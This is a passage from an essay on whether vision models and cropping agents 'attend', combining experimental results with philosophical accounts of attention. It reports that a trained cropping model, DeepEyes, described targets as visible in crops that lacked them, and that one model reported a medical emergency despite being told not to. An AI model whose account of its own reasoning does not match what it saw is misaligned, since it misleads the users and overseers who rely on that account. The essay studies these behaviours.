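They applied this to photos paired with questions about writing in the picture, such as the name on a sign. For each photo, they added up *r* inside a box around the answer and divided the total by the average total for same-sized boxes across the picture. This ratio was above 1 in most layers of the four models they examined, so the question changed which patches the answer drew on, usually in favour of the relevant ones.

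This is a form of top-down control, but it may be fairly crude. If a photo contains only one sign, a model could get a high score by linking any question about words to any writing. *LookWise* (2026) reports that attention maps often merge nearby objects of the same category into a single region. A question about people may direct attention weights to a crowd without picking out any particular person.

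### Counting ribs and missing a star

A task can cause people to miss things in plain view. In one experiment, about half the people who counted basketball passes in a video failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. Psychologists call this *inattentional blindness*. It affects experts too. In 2013 Trafton Drew and colleagues added a matchbook-sized image of a gorilla to a chest scan, and 83 per cent of radiologists searching for lung nodules failed to report it, though many had looked straight at it.

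Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested whether a task has a similar effect on AI models. Shin pasted either a yellow star or a faint disc onto the left or right lung in 12 chest images, making 48 pictures. Four models received each picture with two different instructions. One was to count the pairs of ribs carefully, and the other was to describe everything they saw, "including anything unexpected or artificial". Two language models judged whether each answer mentioned the pasted object.

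The table gives the share of answers that mentioned the star:

| Model | Counting ribs | Describing everything | Counting, 8 distinct radiographs | Describing, 8 distinct radiographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.94 |

The last two columns are there because Shin later found mistakes in the images. Two of the 12 were duplicates of others, one was a labelled anatomical drawing, and one was a photograph of old X-ray equipment. Removing these left eight distinct radiographs. The differences between the two instructions remained, though for the disc they were no longer statistically significant in the two Claude models.

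The wording of the instructions is a bigger problem. The second instruction removed the counting task, but it also told the models what to look for by mentioning unexpected and artificial things. This seems to have made GPT-4o report objects too readily, since it reported an artificial object in 4 of 11 images that had none. It still reported objects far more often when they were there, so it could detect them. A plain request for a description would have been a better comparison.

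One objection is that the models were only following Shin's instruction to count ribs. A model that doesn't mention a star may have registered it and left it out because nobody asked about it. Shin replies that the human error also comes from an instruction, since people miss the gorilla because someone told them to count passes. On this view, following instructions is how a task takes effect in both cases, so it is not a rival explanation.

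The reply shows that the human and machine omissions have similar causes, but not that they are the same kind of omission. In the gorilla experiment, the researchers asked people afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, so anyone who had noticed the gorilla but hadn't thought it worth mentioning could say so. Shin's second instruction shows that a model can report the star in a separate trial, but doesn't show what the model registered while counting. A follow-up question wouldn't settle this either, because the model could use the image tokens again, whereas a person has only their memory of the video.

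Shin's other experiments favour the obedience explanation. In one, the models read 64 written radiology cases, each describing a lung nodule and an unrelated emergency, such as air trapped around a lung. Asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the emergency in 8 per cent of cases. When told to report only the nodule, none of the four models mentioned the emergency. The cases contained no images, so poor image recognition can't explain the omissions. Claude Opus 4.8, which Shin tested on 24 of the cases, mentioned the emergency 96 per cent of the time even when explicitly told not to. In one answer it wrote that it couldn't "ethically ignore" the finding. A narrow task did not stop at least this model from processing the emergency.

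Shin also concludes that the effect lies in what models report and probably has a different mechanism from human inattentional blindness. LLaVA-1.5's design shows how that could happen, since its image tokens would carry the same information about a star under either instruction. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the designs of the models Shin tested, but researchers could repeat the experiment on an open model and train a probe to detect the star from the activations that produce the rib count. If the probe failed there but succeeded on the image tokens, the task would have kept the star out of the later computation as well as the answer.

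### The right region and the wrong answer

Models also make mistakes about the subject of a question. Zhang and colleagues found that the relevant region received about as much extra attention weight, on average, when the model answered incorrectly as when it answered correctly.

One reason for this is a lack of detail. LLaVA-1.5 answered 51 per cent of questions correctly when the writing took up at least 5 per cent of the picture, but 39 per cent when it took up less than 0.5 per cent. A region that small covers fewer than three of the model's 576 patches, which could be enough to locate a sign but not to read it. Another model, BLIP-2, answered "ama" when the word on the sign was "moma".

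Zhang and colleagues then cropped the relevant region and gave the models the enlarged crop as well as the full picture. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the smallest writing rose from 39 to 70 per cent, and GPT-4o's from 66 to 76 per cent. They also wrote a program that used the model's own attention weights to choose the crop. On V\*, a test of small details in large photos, this raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 42 to 62 per cent, so the weights evidently contained useful information about where to look. But the crop did more than redirect the model, because LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every picture to 336 by 336 pixels and a crop from the original file can restore detail lost in the shrinking.

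Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found that the deeper layers of vision-language models gave the relevant patches more attention weight than other patches, even when the answer was wrong. They used these weights to highlight the region on the original picture, without enlarging it, and then asked the question again. Accuracy improved in models from four families. The highlighting added no detail, so in some cases the models already had enough detail for the right answer but didn't use it well.

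The title of the study overstates this result. An attention weight shows that a later token drew on a patch, but not what information it took. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) provides better evidence that models can contain the right information without using it. The researchers altered familiar images, for instance by changing the number of legs on an animal, and asked the models to count. The models often gave the usual number. Yet probes could read the correct information from the image networks, and in one model the attention weights were higher on the altered details.

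A wrong answer can also come from a missing fact. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, describe a model that said a palace in Shenyang was in Beijing. Asked whether it was the Mukden Palace, the model said it was the Forbidden City, so it had failed to recognise the building. Another model correctly identified a pale tussock moth but wrongly said the species came from North America. For errors like the one about the moth, Vo and colleagues repeated the question with the name included. If that helped, the model had the fact but could not retrieve it from the picture alone. Otherwise, it probably lacked the fact.

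### Learned glimpses

*Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (Mnih, Heess and colleagues, 2014) describes a small network that can choose where to look in an image. At each step the network received a *glimpse*, a sharp patch around one location, sometimes with larger, blurrier patches around it, so that detail fell off with distance from the centre as it does on the retina. It never received the whole image at full resolution.

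The network combined each glimpse *g*ₜ with what it had kept from earlier ones:

*h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *g*ₜ).

One part of the network then used *h*ₜ to choose the next location, and another used it to choose a label. The next glimpse depended on the earlier glimpses and on the task the network was trained for, whereas a saliency model like Itti's chooses locations from the picture alone.

Ordinary training can't directly improve the choice of location, because the network picks a location at random from a distribution, and a calculation of gradients can't pass through that step. Mnih and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. The network received a reward *R* of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Training then changed the weights in proportion to

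(*R* − *b*) · ∂ ln *p*(*l*)/∂*w*,

where *p*(*l*) is the probability of the chosen location and *b* is the reward the network could have expected. Locations that led to better results than expected became more likely, and nobody had to specify where the network should look.

With six glimpses of 8 by 8 pixels, covering at most 384 pixels in total, the network misclassified 1.29 per cent of handwritten digits. An ordinary network that received all 784 pixels misclassified 1.35 per cent. A single glimpse at a random location gave an error rate of 43 per cent, but much of the higher error must come from having one glimpse instead of six. Comparing six chosen glimpses with six random ones would have tested the network's choices more fairly.

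Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to large modern networks in *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception*. Their system, AdaptiveNN, begins with a quick look at the whole scene, then chooses regions to examine closely and stops when it has enough information. When recognising signs in road scenes, it needed up to 28 times less computation than a comparable model. In a search task where the targets could change, it succeeded about 90 per cent of the time, while earlier methods usually managed about 20 per cent. Wang and colleagues also report that its fixations often matched people's, for example on faces and hands, although, as with the DINO attention heads, a system can choose the same place as a person for a different reason.

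In a glimpse model, the choice of where to look determines which details enter the model. If such a model counted ribs without fixating the star, it might have no detailed information about the star to report. It would then leave out the star because it had failed to see it, and not just because it was following its task. Many of the radiologists, however, looked straight at the gorilla without noticing it, as a person can look at a floor without noticing a coin. They needed to do more than point their eyes in the right direction.

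### Reading an upside-down notebook

OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (April 2025) introduced o3 and o4-mini, two models that could crop, enlarge and rotate a picture while reasoning about it. OpenAI reported 95.7 per cent accuracy on the V\* benchmark. It has since withdrawn both models from ChatGPT, but other companies have adopted the method. Google's *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (Doshi, 2026) describes a three-step loop, "Think, Act, Observe", which improved the model's results by 5 to 10 per cent on most vision benchmarks.

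OpenAI's *图像思考* (2025), the Chinese version of the announcement, includes a log of o3 reading a notebook:

1. A user uploads a photo of a notebook and asks what is written on it.
2. The model writes that it needs to inspect the text and opens the image file with a software tool.
3. It writes that the text is upside down and rotates the picture.
4. It crops the lower part of the picture to focus on the writing, and rotates the crop as well.
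5. It answers that the notebook says "4th February – finish roadmap."

The whole process took 20 seconds. In such a loop, the model writes a command as text, and a separate program carries it out. The system then adds the new picture to the model's input, which also includes the question and everything the model has written. The next command can therefore depend on both the task and the result of the previous command.

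Rotating a picture adds no information, but it may help a network that has learned mostly from upright text. Enlarging a crop can restore detail that the model lost when it shrank the full picture. Both operations use only the original file.

Using image tools is not always a way of looking. In another example in the log, o3 solved a maze by writing a program that searched the pixel values for a path, so the model used the picture mainly as a table of numbers.

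### Whether the models use what they crop

A log of crops makes it natural to assume that the model answered from what the crops showed. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, tested part of this assumption by tracking two open models as they learned to crop and zoom. At each stage of training, they measured accuracy with and without the tool. They could then split any improvement into two parts:

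change with the tool = change without the tool + change in the gap between them.

If accuracy with the tool rises from 60 to 75 per cent while accuracy without it rises from 62 to 74, 12 of the 15 points reflect a general improvement. The other three come from the gap between the two accuracies, which went from −2 to +1. Across six benchmarks, Ma and colleagues found that general improvement accounted for most of the gains. Training also reduced the harm the tool did, but it did little to help the models use crops to correct answers they got wrong without the tool.

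Cropping an image can lead a model to a wrong answer by removing context. *LookWise* gives the example of a model asked what a sign prohibits. Given a crop of the words "SLOW DOWN", the model answered "slow down", but the correct answer was "speeding".

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, tested more directly whether models use their crops. On V\*, they sometimes replaced a model's first crop with one from elsewhere in the image that did not contain the target. DeepEyes's responses described the target as visible in 98.8 per cent of these replacement crops. Another model, CodeV, produced responses that described the target as missing from 87.9 per cent of crops that did contain it, although its training had rewarded it for zooming in on the right place.

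Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training to find out how this happened. The model's accuracy on V\* without the tool rose from 71.9 to 83.3 per cent, so it needed the crops less. Over the same period, the rate at which it described a missing target as present rose from 51.7 to 100 per cent. The training rewarded correct answers, so a model that could answer from the full picture lost no reward by misdescribing the crop. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the training questions were too easy.

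They therefore trained a new model, FaithTWI, on questions that it answered more accurately with the right crop than without it. They also gave it some unanswerable questions. It claimed to see the target in 2.2 per cent of the wrong crops and missed it in 8.7 per cent of the right ones. On a benchmark of very large images, it scored 77.3 per cent with cropping and 71.5 per cent without. A model can learn to use what it crops, but a high score is poor evidence that a model does this, since one that never cropped scored 88.5 per cent on V\*, close to FaithTWI's 90.1 per cent. Neither OpenAI nor Google reported a test with swapped crops when announcing its models.

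### Seeing as knowing how the view would change

Choosing crops doesn't help a model see if it ignores them. In 2001 the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë argued that seeing is a way of exploring the world that depends on a practical mastery of how sensory input changes with movement. They called these patterns of change *sensorimotor contingencies*. For example, a dog's image on your retina grows as you walk towards it, and as you walk around it, its far side comes into view and its near side disappears. On their view, you see the dog by using your grasp of these patterns, and you don't need a complete picture of it in your head.

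They drew on experiments with devices that turn a camera's picture into a pattern of vibrations on a blind person's skin. People who controlled the camera themselves came to perceive objects in front of them, but without that control they felt only the vibrations.

People can see without moving, which is a natural objection to O'Regan and Noë's view. Helmholtz, for example, read letters in his dark box without moving his eyes. O'Regan and Noë can reply that seeing requires mastery of how sensory input changes with movement, which a person keeps while standing still. This reply doesn't apply to a fixed image classifier, which has never moved and has had no chance to learn what movement does.

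A model that crops a stored picture meets the requirement only in part. Its input does change with its actions in regular ways. Moving the crop to the right shifts things in it to the left, and zooming in gives more detail, up to the resolution of the file. But if the picture shows a dog, the model can't see behind the dog or past a rock that hides its legs. These patterns govern exploring a picture, and they differ from those that govern exploring a real dog. People can't see behind a photographed dog either, but they have walked around real dogs.

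The model must also have some grasp of the patterns. DeepEyes seems to lack even a basic grasp, because it accepted almost any crop as the one its command specified. FaithTWI did much better, but the test required it only to recognise whether the target was present. A harder test would return a crop showing the right kind of object from the wrong part of the picture. A model that understood the effect of its command should detect that the surroundings were wrong.

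*Thinking Without Images* (2026) comes closer to this kind of knowledge in one respect. Its model names a region and predicts in writing what a closer look would reveal, instead of cropping the image. However, the model receives no new image to confirm or correct the prediction, and it might base the prediction on what such regions usually contain.

A robot's camera can move through the world, but many robot systems don't use this movement to choose where to look. *VLA-Thinker* (2026) gives a robot-control model a tool for zooming in, but the tool only crops an image that the model has already received. AdaptiveNN's robot version likewise chooses regions within the camera's view. If the camera is fixed above a table, moving the arm changes what is in the picture but not the viewpoint. If the camera is on the arm or on a moving robot, its movement produces patterns that a still picture can't,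 as nearby things shift more than distant ones and hidden surfaces come into view.

O'Regan and Noë applied their idea to machines, using the example of a missile guidance system that follows an aeroplane. They said the system has mastered the patterns involved in tracking if it "knows" how speeding up or turning will change the image in its camera. They thought visual awareness required more, including the use of this mastery in thought and planning. By their standard, a robot's moving camera makes mastery possible but doesn't guarantee it, since a controller might learn which movement to make for each image without registering how its movements change the next one. Engineers could test for this by replacing the live camera feed with a recording from an earlier run. If nothing in the robot's internal states or behaviour changed when the images stopped depending on its movements, its skill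 at grasping objects would be no evidence of mastery in O'Regan and Noë's sense.

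## Philosophical accounts of attention applied to vision models

A vision model that crops a photo before answering a question attends to part of the photo under the broad definition of attention as selection. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed narrower definitions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Attention* lists the nature of attention's selectivity among their main disagreements. Whether a vision model attends may therefore depend on the definition used.

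Suppose a photo shows five dogs in a park, one of them a terrier with a red collar and a small name tag. Three systems process the photo, and each gives a correct answer:

- An image classifier outputs "dog".
- A vision-language model receives the question "What colour is the terrier's collar?" and answers "red".
- A looking agent receives the question "What name is on the tag?", crops the area around the terrier's neck, and reads "Biscuit" from the crop.

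### James on taking possession

In 1890 the psychologist William James described attention as "the taking possession by the mind, in clear and vivid form" of one of several objects or trains of thought. He said it involves concentrating consciousness and withdrawing from some things in order to deal effectively with others. A system fits the whole description only if it is a conscious mind that withdraws from some of the things available to it in order to deal with another.

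The classifier doesn't withdraw from anything in order to deal with the terrier, since its label would be equally correct for any of the five dogs. The vision-language model comes closer, because its answer has to depend on one particular collar. The looking agent withdraws from the other dogs more literally, by leaving them out of the crop. But we have no good evidence that either system is conscious, and theories differ on what such evidence would be. (Attention schema theory, for example, ties consciousness to a system's model of its own attention.)

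James also suggested that attention might consist of just two processes, adjusting the sense organs and preparing inwardly for what one is about to perceive. He took an example of the second from Helmholtz. If you play a G on the piano and then a low C, keeping the G in mind helps you hear it as an overtone within the C.

Cropping is a little like adjusting a sense organ. The question about the collar also prepares the vision-language model in a way, because it produces queries that can match the keys of the collar's patches. A machine might have both of James's processes without being conscious. If those processes are enough for attention, the machine would count as attending under his explanation of attention but not under his description, which requires consciousness.

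Helmholtz's overtone is also a problem for attention maps. The overtone and the rest of the note come from the same place, so no picture of locations could show which one a person is attending to. Similarly, a question about the collar's colour and one about its material could produce the same map.

### Limited capacity as a reason to select

In 1958, Donald Broadbent proposed an explanation of why people have to select from what they sense, using ideas that engineers had developed for telephone exchanges. On his model, two systems process sensory information one after the other. The first automatically handles everything that reaches the senses but registers only simple properties. The second works out what things are and what they mean but can handle much less. For example, you can't help hearing that people are talking in the next room, but to find out what they are saying you have to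 listen to them and not to something else. Many psychologists came to identify attention with information getting through this bottleneck to the second system.

*Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention* summarises John Tsotsos's view that attention keeps vision manageable. This view gives a mathematical reason for processing only parts of the input. A system that treated every possible group of patches in a 196-patch image as a candidate object would have to consider 2¹⁹⁶ groups, or about 10⁵⁹. If it limited itself to a region of 16 patches, it would have 65,536 groups to consider.

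Self-attention avoids this explosion by comparing patches in pairs. With 197 tokens, each head computes 38,809 weights. Self-attention weighs all the patches at once, and every patch goes through every layer, so the classifier does not need to limit processing to part of the photo.

The classifier does have a narrow stage: in the small model described earlier, the 196 patch tokens contain 75,264 numbers, while the class token that determines the label contains only 384. Broadbent's second system has to leave some information out, but the class token can summarise all the patches by blending them, and could give each one the same weight.

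The softmax makes image patches compete for weight, because one patch can gain weight only if others lose it. This does not show that self-attention has limited capacity, since a competition can produce a winner however much capacity is available. The neuroscientists Robert Desimone and John Duncan proposed that attention in the brain works through such competitions, with a top-down signal that favours some competitors. A question may have a similar effect on a vision-language model's attention weights. *Imagine No Resources*, a 2026 paper subtitled "Attention Is Selection and Normalization for Choice", also offers an alternative to the limited-capacity theories that have long dominated research on attention, and the softmax is a kind of normalisation.

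The vision-language model is closer to *late selection*, a rival to Broadbent's theory. Defenders of late selection held that people automatically process nearly everything they perceive, and that attention affects only what they become conscious of and remember. This is false of people, because attention changes activity even in the lateral geniculate nuclei, which relay signals from the eyes to the visual cortex. But in a typical vision-language model, the image network finishes processing the image before the question has any effect. The model still lacks the bottleneck that late selection assumed, since the answer can draw on all the image tokens.

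Researchers could test for a less obvious limit on capacity. Nilli Lavie's *load theory* predicts that people process irrelevant things less when their main task is perceptually demanding. Shin's rib-counting experiment could include an easy count and a hard one, and researchers could probe the language model's activations for the star during each. If the star's signal were weaker during the hard count, counting the ribs and processing the star might be competing for capacity.

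The looking agent has a much clearer reason to select. Suppose its limit is 576 image tokens per picture, as in LLaVA-1.5, with patches 14 pixels wide. Suppose also that the park photo is 4,032 pixels on each side:

| | Shrunken photo | Full photo | One full-detail crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width in pixels | 336 | 4,032 | 336 |
| Image tokens | 576 | 82,944 | 576 |
| Self-attention weights per head | 332,000 | 6.9 billion | 332,000 |
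| Share of the scene | All | All | 1/144 |
| Width of the name tag in pixels | 10 | 120 | 120 |

The full photo has 144 times as many tokens as the shrunken one and needs about 20,700 times as many attention weights. Gwern has compiled research on ways to make attention more efficient for long inputs. An agent limited to 576 tokens can either take in the whole park, with the tag narrower than one patch, or take in the tag in detail and almost none of the park. If it kept crops of all 144 regions in its input, it would be back to 82,944 tokens.

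This is quite close to Broadbent's model. The shrunken photo shows everything in low detail, and the agent has to choose what to process in high detail. However, the limit depends on the agent's computing resources. With enough memory, it could process the full photo without cropping, and on a capacity account it would then no longer need attention to read the tag. It seems odd that a system could lose the ability to attend simply by gaining memory.

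Experiments on people also raise doubts about whether limited capacity fully explains why we select what to attend to. In the 1970s, Ulric Neisser and colleagues found that, with training, people could do two demanding tasks at once with little interference. Neisser suggested that people often need to select because they have only one body to coordinate. For example, people can't look in two directions at once, however much information their brains can handle.

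### Wu on selecting in order to act

Alan Allport and Odmar Neumann extended this idea in 1987. Even with unlimited processing capacity, a person has to connect one of many possible targets to one of many possible responses (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, review of Wayne Wu's book on attention). For example, if you could throw any of several balls to any of several dogs, you have to choose one ball and one dog in order to act.

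Wu, in *Attention as Selection for Action Defended*, offers this as a sufficient condition for attention:

If a subject *S* selects *X* to guide a response, then *S* attends to *X*.

In *What is Attention?*, he makes the stronger claim that attending to something *is* selecting it for action. His main argument is that psychologists already rely on the weaker condition. They tell people to respond to a target and count a correct response as evidence of attention, because people must select the target to respond correctly. Scientists have adapted such tasks for bees, which have no neocortex, and credit the bees with attention because they respond selectively to a location.

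If the mechanism can differ that much, we can't rule out a vision-language model just because it uses self-attention. The model uses one collar out of everything in the photo to guide its answer, which we could check by changing the collar's colour. The looking agent selects twice, when it chooses the crop and when it reads the tag. Both therefore meet the condition if they are subjects and their outputs are responses in Wu's sense. Wu counts mental actions such as remembering and reasoning, so an output need not be a bodily movement. Allport was stricter and thought attention depended on the subject's ability to act voluntarily.

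It is harder to say whether the classifier attends, because philosophers disagree about whether selecting something for a task always involves attending to it, even in people. Buehler, in *Seeing Circles*, denies that it does, and has used a 2009 experiment by Joo and colleagues as evidence. After spotting one target in a rapid series of pictures, people often miss a second one that follows soon after, but in this experiment they could still judge which of two groups of circles had the larger average size. Wu replies that they had lost focused attention but were still attending to the average in a distributed way.

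If using an average can be attention, the small network that tells day from night by average brightness may also qualify. I think the best way to exclude it is to require that a system could have responded to something else. The people in the experiment could have judged the number of circles instead, but the network can only respond to average brightness. A fixed classifier likewise can respond to a given photo in only one way, so it doesn't have to settle on one of many possible connections between target and response.

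The looking agent also raises the question, which Henry discusses in *Attention as Selection for Action*, of whether attention is an action or a reflex. If attention is an action, it seems to need an earlier act of attention to select its target, and so on without end, but if it is a reflex, it is hard to see what the agent contributes. In the looking agent, the regress ends in a calculation that produces the crop command. Calling this calculation a reflex is not enough to show that the machine doesn't act, because what a person does also results from brain processes that are not themselves actions. To deny that the machine acts, we would need to find another difference between it and a person.

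### Mole on doing a task in unison

On Christopher Mole's account, a person fully attends to a task when the mental processes that could serve the task are serving it and not doing something else. He denies that attention is any particular process, and compares it to an orchestra playing in unison. No single musician's playing is the unison, and the same notes might be part of it on one occasion but not on another. *Attention Is Cognitive Unison* concludes that no particular cognitive activity is sufficient for attention or even a very reliable sign of it. If Mole is right, an attention map can't by itself show that a model attends, however accurately it displays the weights.

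On this account, whether a model can attend depends on what counts as its task. Everything in a classifier helps to produce the label, so if labelling is its task, the classifier is always in perfect unison and never distracted. This version of the account is too permissive, since it implies that a thermostat also attends. A more plausible version requires the system to understand its task to some degree, and a classifier does not represent labelling as something it is supposed to do.

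A vision-language model at least represents its task, in the tokens of the question. But its image network processes the grass and the other dogs as thoroughly as the terrier, so at best the model attends partly. Mole thinks people also attend only partly most of the time. Philipp Koralus has suggested understanding divided attention by analogy with answering a question, which suits a system whose task is to answer one.

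It can also be unclear which task a model is doing. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned medical emergencies when Shin had told it to report only a lung nodule. If its task was to follow the instruction, some of its processing served something else, but that processing was part of the unison if the task was to help the patient.

Mole's account explains especially well what is wrong with an agent that ignores its crops. DeepEyes did not use its crops to reach its answers, whereas FaithTWI mostly did. On Mole's account, two agents could therefore make the same crop and give the same correct answer, but only the one that used the crop to reach its answer would be attending.

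### Watzl on priorities

Sebastian Watzl agrees that attention need not serve action or make up for limited capacity. In his view, attention is the process that gives a mind's states an order of priority. When you read the tag, your perception of the name has priority over your perception of the grass and your thoughts about lunch. On this account, attention ranks mental states, not the things in front of you. To have attention, a system must therefore have several mental states and a structure that gives some of them priority over others.

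Self-attention produces too many rankings, because each token's weights rank all the tokens and the small classifier computes 14,184 sets of weights for one photo, one for each token in each head. One set may rank the tag above the grass and another below it. Watzl allows a ranking to leave some pairs unranked, but keeping only the orderings shared by all the sets might leave almost nothing. Averaging the sets would give a single ranking, but that ranking would come from the researcher's method unless the model used it too.

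A question makes some patches matter more to a vision-language model's answer. To show that this is a priority structure, researchers would need to find states that took precedence in several parts of the model's processing, such as what it reported and what it did next. The looking agent comes closer to having such a structure. A square tag 10 pixels wide takes up about half a patch before cropping and about 73 patches in the crop, and the tokens for those patches remain available at every later step. If the agent uses those tokens, the tag has a sort of priority throughout the agent's later processing. Whether this amounts to attention depends on whether the states that gain priority are mental.

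Watzl also argues that every conscious creature is attentive, because a mind without priorities would have no point of view. If he is right, a machine needs priorities to be conscious, but it doesn't follow that having them is enough.

### Campbell on thinking of something as "that"

Someone in a park points towards five dogs and says, "That dog is muddy." You have to pick out the dog they mean. John Campbell argues that we know which thing is meant, and can think of it as "that", because we consciously attend to it.

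Campbell supports this with the inference "That dog is muddy; that dog is a terrier; so that dog is a muddy terrier." The inference is valid only if "that dog" refers to the same dog both times, and he thinks this requires keeping our attention on it. If our attention moved from a muddy spaniel to a clean terrier, both premises could be true and the conclusion false.

The classifier has no equivalent of the demonstrative "that". Its label means only that there is a dog, and it would still be correct if another dog replaced the terrier. The vision-language model can produce the words "that dog", but it may have learned to use them without keeping track of one animal. A good test would be to mark the terrier with a box, ask about its breed and coat, and swap the two dogs' coats between trials. If the model combined "muddy" and "terrier" only when both applied to the marked dog, it would meet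 part of Campbell's requirement.

Imogen Dickie has argued that attention can fix what we are thinking about because it tracks an object over time. An agent that examines an image by cropping it can store the crop's coordinates and return to them. In a still photo of a terrier, this works as well as tracking the terrier, but in a video the terrier may walk away from those coordinates. For the agent's attention to fix on the terrier in the way Dickie describes, the agent would need to follow the terrier, not just remember a location.

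Passing all these tests would not show that a model is conscious, as Campbell requires. Michael Barkasi has suggested a less demanding role for attention, which a machine could fill more easily. In this role, attention sets targets and regulates the flow of visual information. But Peter Geach warned in 1956 that "attended to" may be only another name for the relation between perception and judgement that we are trying to explain. Calling a patch's weight "attention" therefore doesn't explain how a model could refer to a dog.

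### What the verdicts depend on

In the table, "open" means that the evidence so far doesn't settle the matter.

| Account | Image classifier | Vision-language model with a task | Looking agent | Disputed term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James: a conscious mind withdraws from some things to deal with another | No | Open: selects, but may not be conscious | Open: selects, but may not be conscious | "mind" |
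| Broadbent and Tsotsos: limited capacity forces selection | No | No | Yes, within its token limit | "capacity" |
| Wu: a subject selects something to guide a response | No | Yes, if it is a subject that acts | Yes, if it is a subject that acts | "subject", "action" |
| Mole: the processes that could serve a task are serving it | No | Partly, if the question is its task | Only if it uses its crops | "task" |
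| Watzl: a subject's mental states have an order of priority | No | Open | Partly, if its states are mental | "mental state" |
| Campbell: conscious attention lets a subject think of a thing as "that" | No | Open | Open | "subject", "conscious" |

The capacity row is the only one that does not depend on whether the system has a mind or a task of its own, probably because Broadbent took his idea from engineering. Levine, in *paradigms of attention*, discusses Graham Burnett's 2026 history of the idea that attention means selecting information for a task. Much of the American research behind that idea served military purposes, such as tracking a stimulus and reacting to it, and Levine adds that computers provided a powerful metaphor. Psychologists had modelled this condition on machines, so it is unsurprising that a machine meets it, and the "yes" in that row is weak evidence of anything mental.

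On the other accounts, we could describe the same cropping as attention or as a calculation that only resembles it. Anyone who thinks bees are subjects because they respond flexibly to what they perceive has some reason to count the looking agent as one too. But if a subject must be conscious or have interests of its own, experiments on cropping cannot provide the evidence needed.

### Whether the shared word misleads

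Using the word "attention" for machines may be harmless if nobody expects it to explain much. Grace Lindsay's 2020 review, *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, describes attention as the ability to flexibly control limited computational resources. This description is broad enough to connect work in all three fields without implying that they study the same mechanism. Psychologists don't agree on a strict definition. *Attention is doing just fine! Just don't take it too seriously* (2025) argues that the word has worked well as a loose concept, and that insisting on one definition can mislead researchers.

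Cameron Buckner finds real similarities. One chapter of his book discusses how language-processing algorithms implement forms of James's attention, according to the *Review of Cameron J. Buckner's From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*. The similarity is clearest in inward preparation, because the queries computed from a question favour some information over the rest, much as imagining a G favours one overtone. *From generative AI to the brain* (2025) suggests that bottom-up attention could be seen as a limited variant of self-attention. But it finds a key difference from top-down attention, in which higher regions of the brain send signals that alter processing in sensory areas, because machine learning has no such separation between regions.

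Mehrani and Tsotsos think that using the word "attention" for both models and people has already caused confusion, because it led people to credit the success of vision transformers to attention before anyone had checked whether self-attention had the effects that attention has in people. When they tested it, self-attention mostly failed to highlight odd items. Their complaint is fair for the classifier, which doesn't count as attending under any account in the table. It is less convincing for a looking agent, because the best reason to say it attends is how it chooses and uses its crops, and that doesn't depend on what engineers call the operation inside each layer.

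Psychologists have had the same trouble with the word. Broadbent complained in 1982 that people used it for "a mysterious asset or energy". Wu (2025), in *Mechanistic disunity as attention in crisis*, argues that attention is what we are trying to explain and doesn't itself explain anything. Likewise, saying that a model found the collar "because it attended to it" doesn't explain the model's answer. To explain it, we would have to describe how the question changed the weights and what information the model took from the collar's patches.

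The word "attention" can also suggest that a model is responsible for what it attends to. We criticise an employer who, out of prejudice, looks only for the flaws in certain people's CVs, but we don't criticise someone for turning towards a gunshot. Susanna Siegel's explanation is that attention is open to rational criticism only when the conclusion of an inference controls it.

In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) apply this to language models. They remark that what engineers call "attention" may not be attention, and that even if it is, we can't tell whether it is the kind open to rational appraisal without first knowing whether the model makes inferences. They doubt that it does, and argue that if language models think, they probably only associate one thought with another. One of their reasons is that a conversation leaves the weights unchanged, so the model can't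 gain a belief from it to reason from.

That argument is less persuasive for a looking agent. When o3 wrote that the notebook's text was upside down and then rotated the picture, any judgement it made was about one photo and could be a passing state of the activations. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count passing judgements as thoughts. Researchers could change the sentence to say the text was upright and see whether the model still rotated the picture. If it stopped, the sentence was controlling what the model did next. They would still need to find out whether the model had inferred that the text was upside down or had only associated pictures like this one with that sentence.

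## Whether the directedness belongs to the model

Suppose the looking agent from the park passes every test so far. One of its states represents the terrier's name tag, it selects the tag from everything else in the photo, and it uses the crop to answer "Biscuit". A critic can still object that the agent's states have only derived intentionality, which comes from the people who took the photo and read the answer.

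### Searle's argument

John Searle gave the best-known argument for this view in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in Chinese characters, and the person looks up their shapes and passes other characters back. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but the person in the room understands none of it. Applied to a vision model, the argument runs:

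1. A computer running a program changes symbols according to their form alone. A vision model multiplies and adds the numbers in the same way whether they came from a dog or a random number generator.
2. Mental states have content. Seeing a dog is about a dog.
3. Following rules about form is not enough for content, as the person in the room shows.
4. So running a program is not enough to give a computer mental states.
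5. The computer has no other feature that could give its states content.
6. Its inputs and outputs do mean something to the people who build and use it. So any aboutness it seems to have comes from them.

Searle needs something like premise 5 because step 4 rules out only one way of getting content. He accepted that a machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, but denied that a program could supply them.

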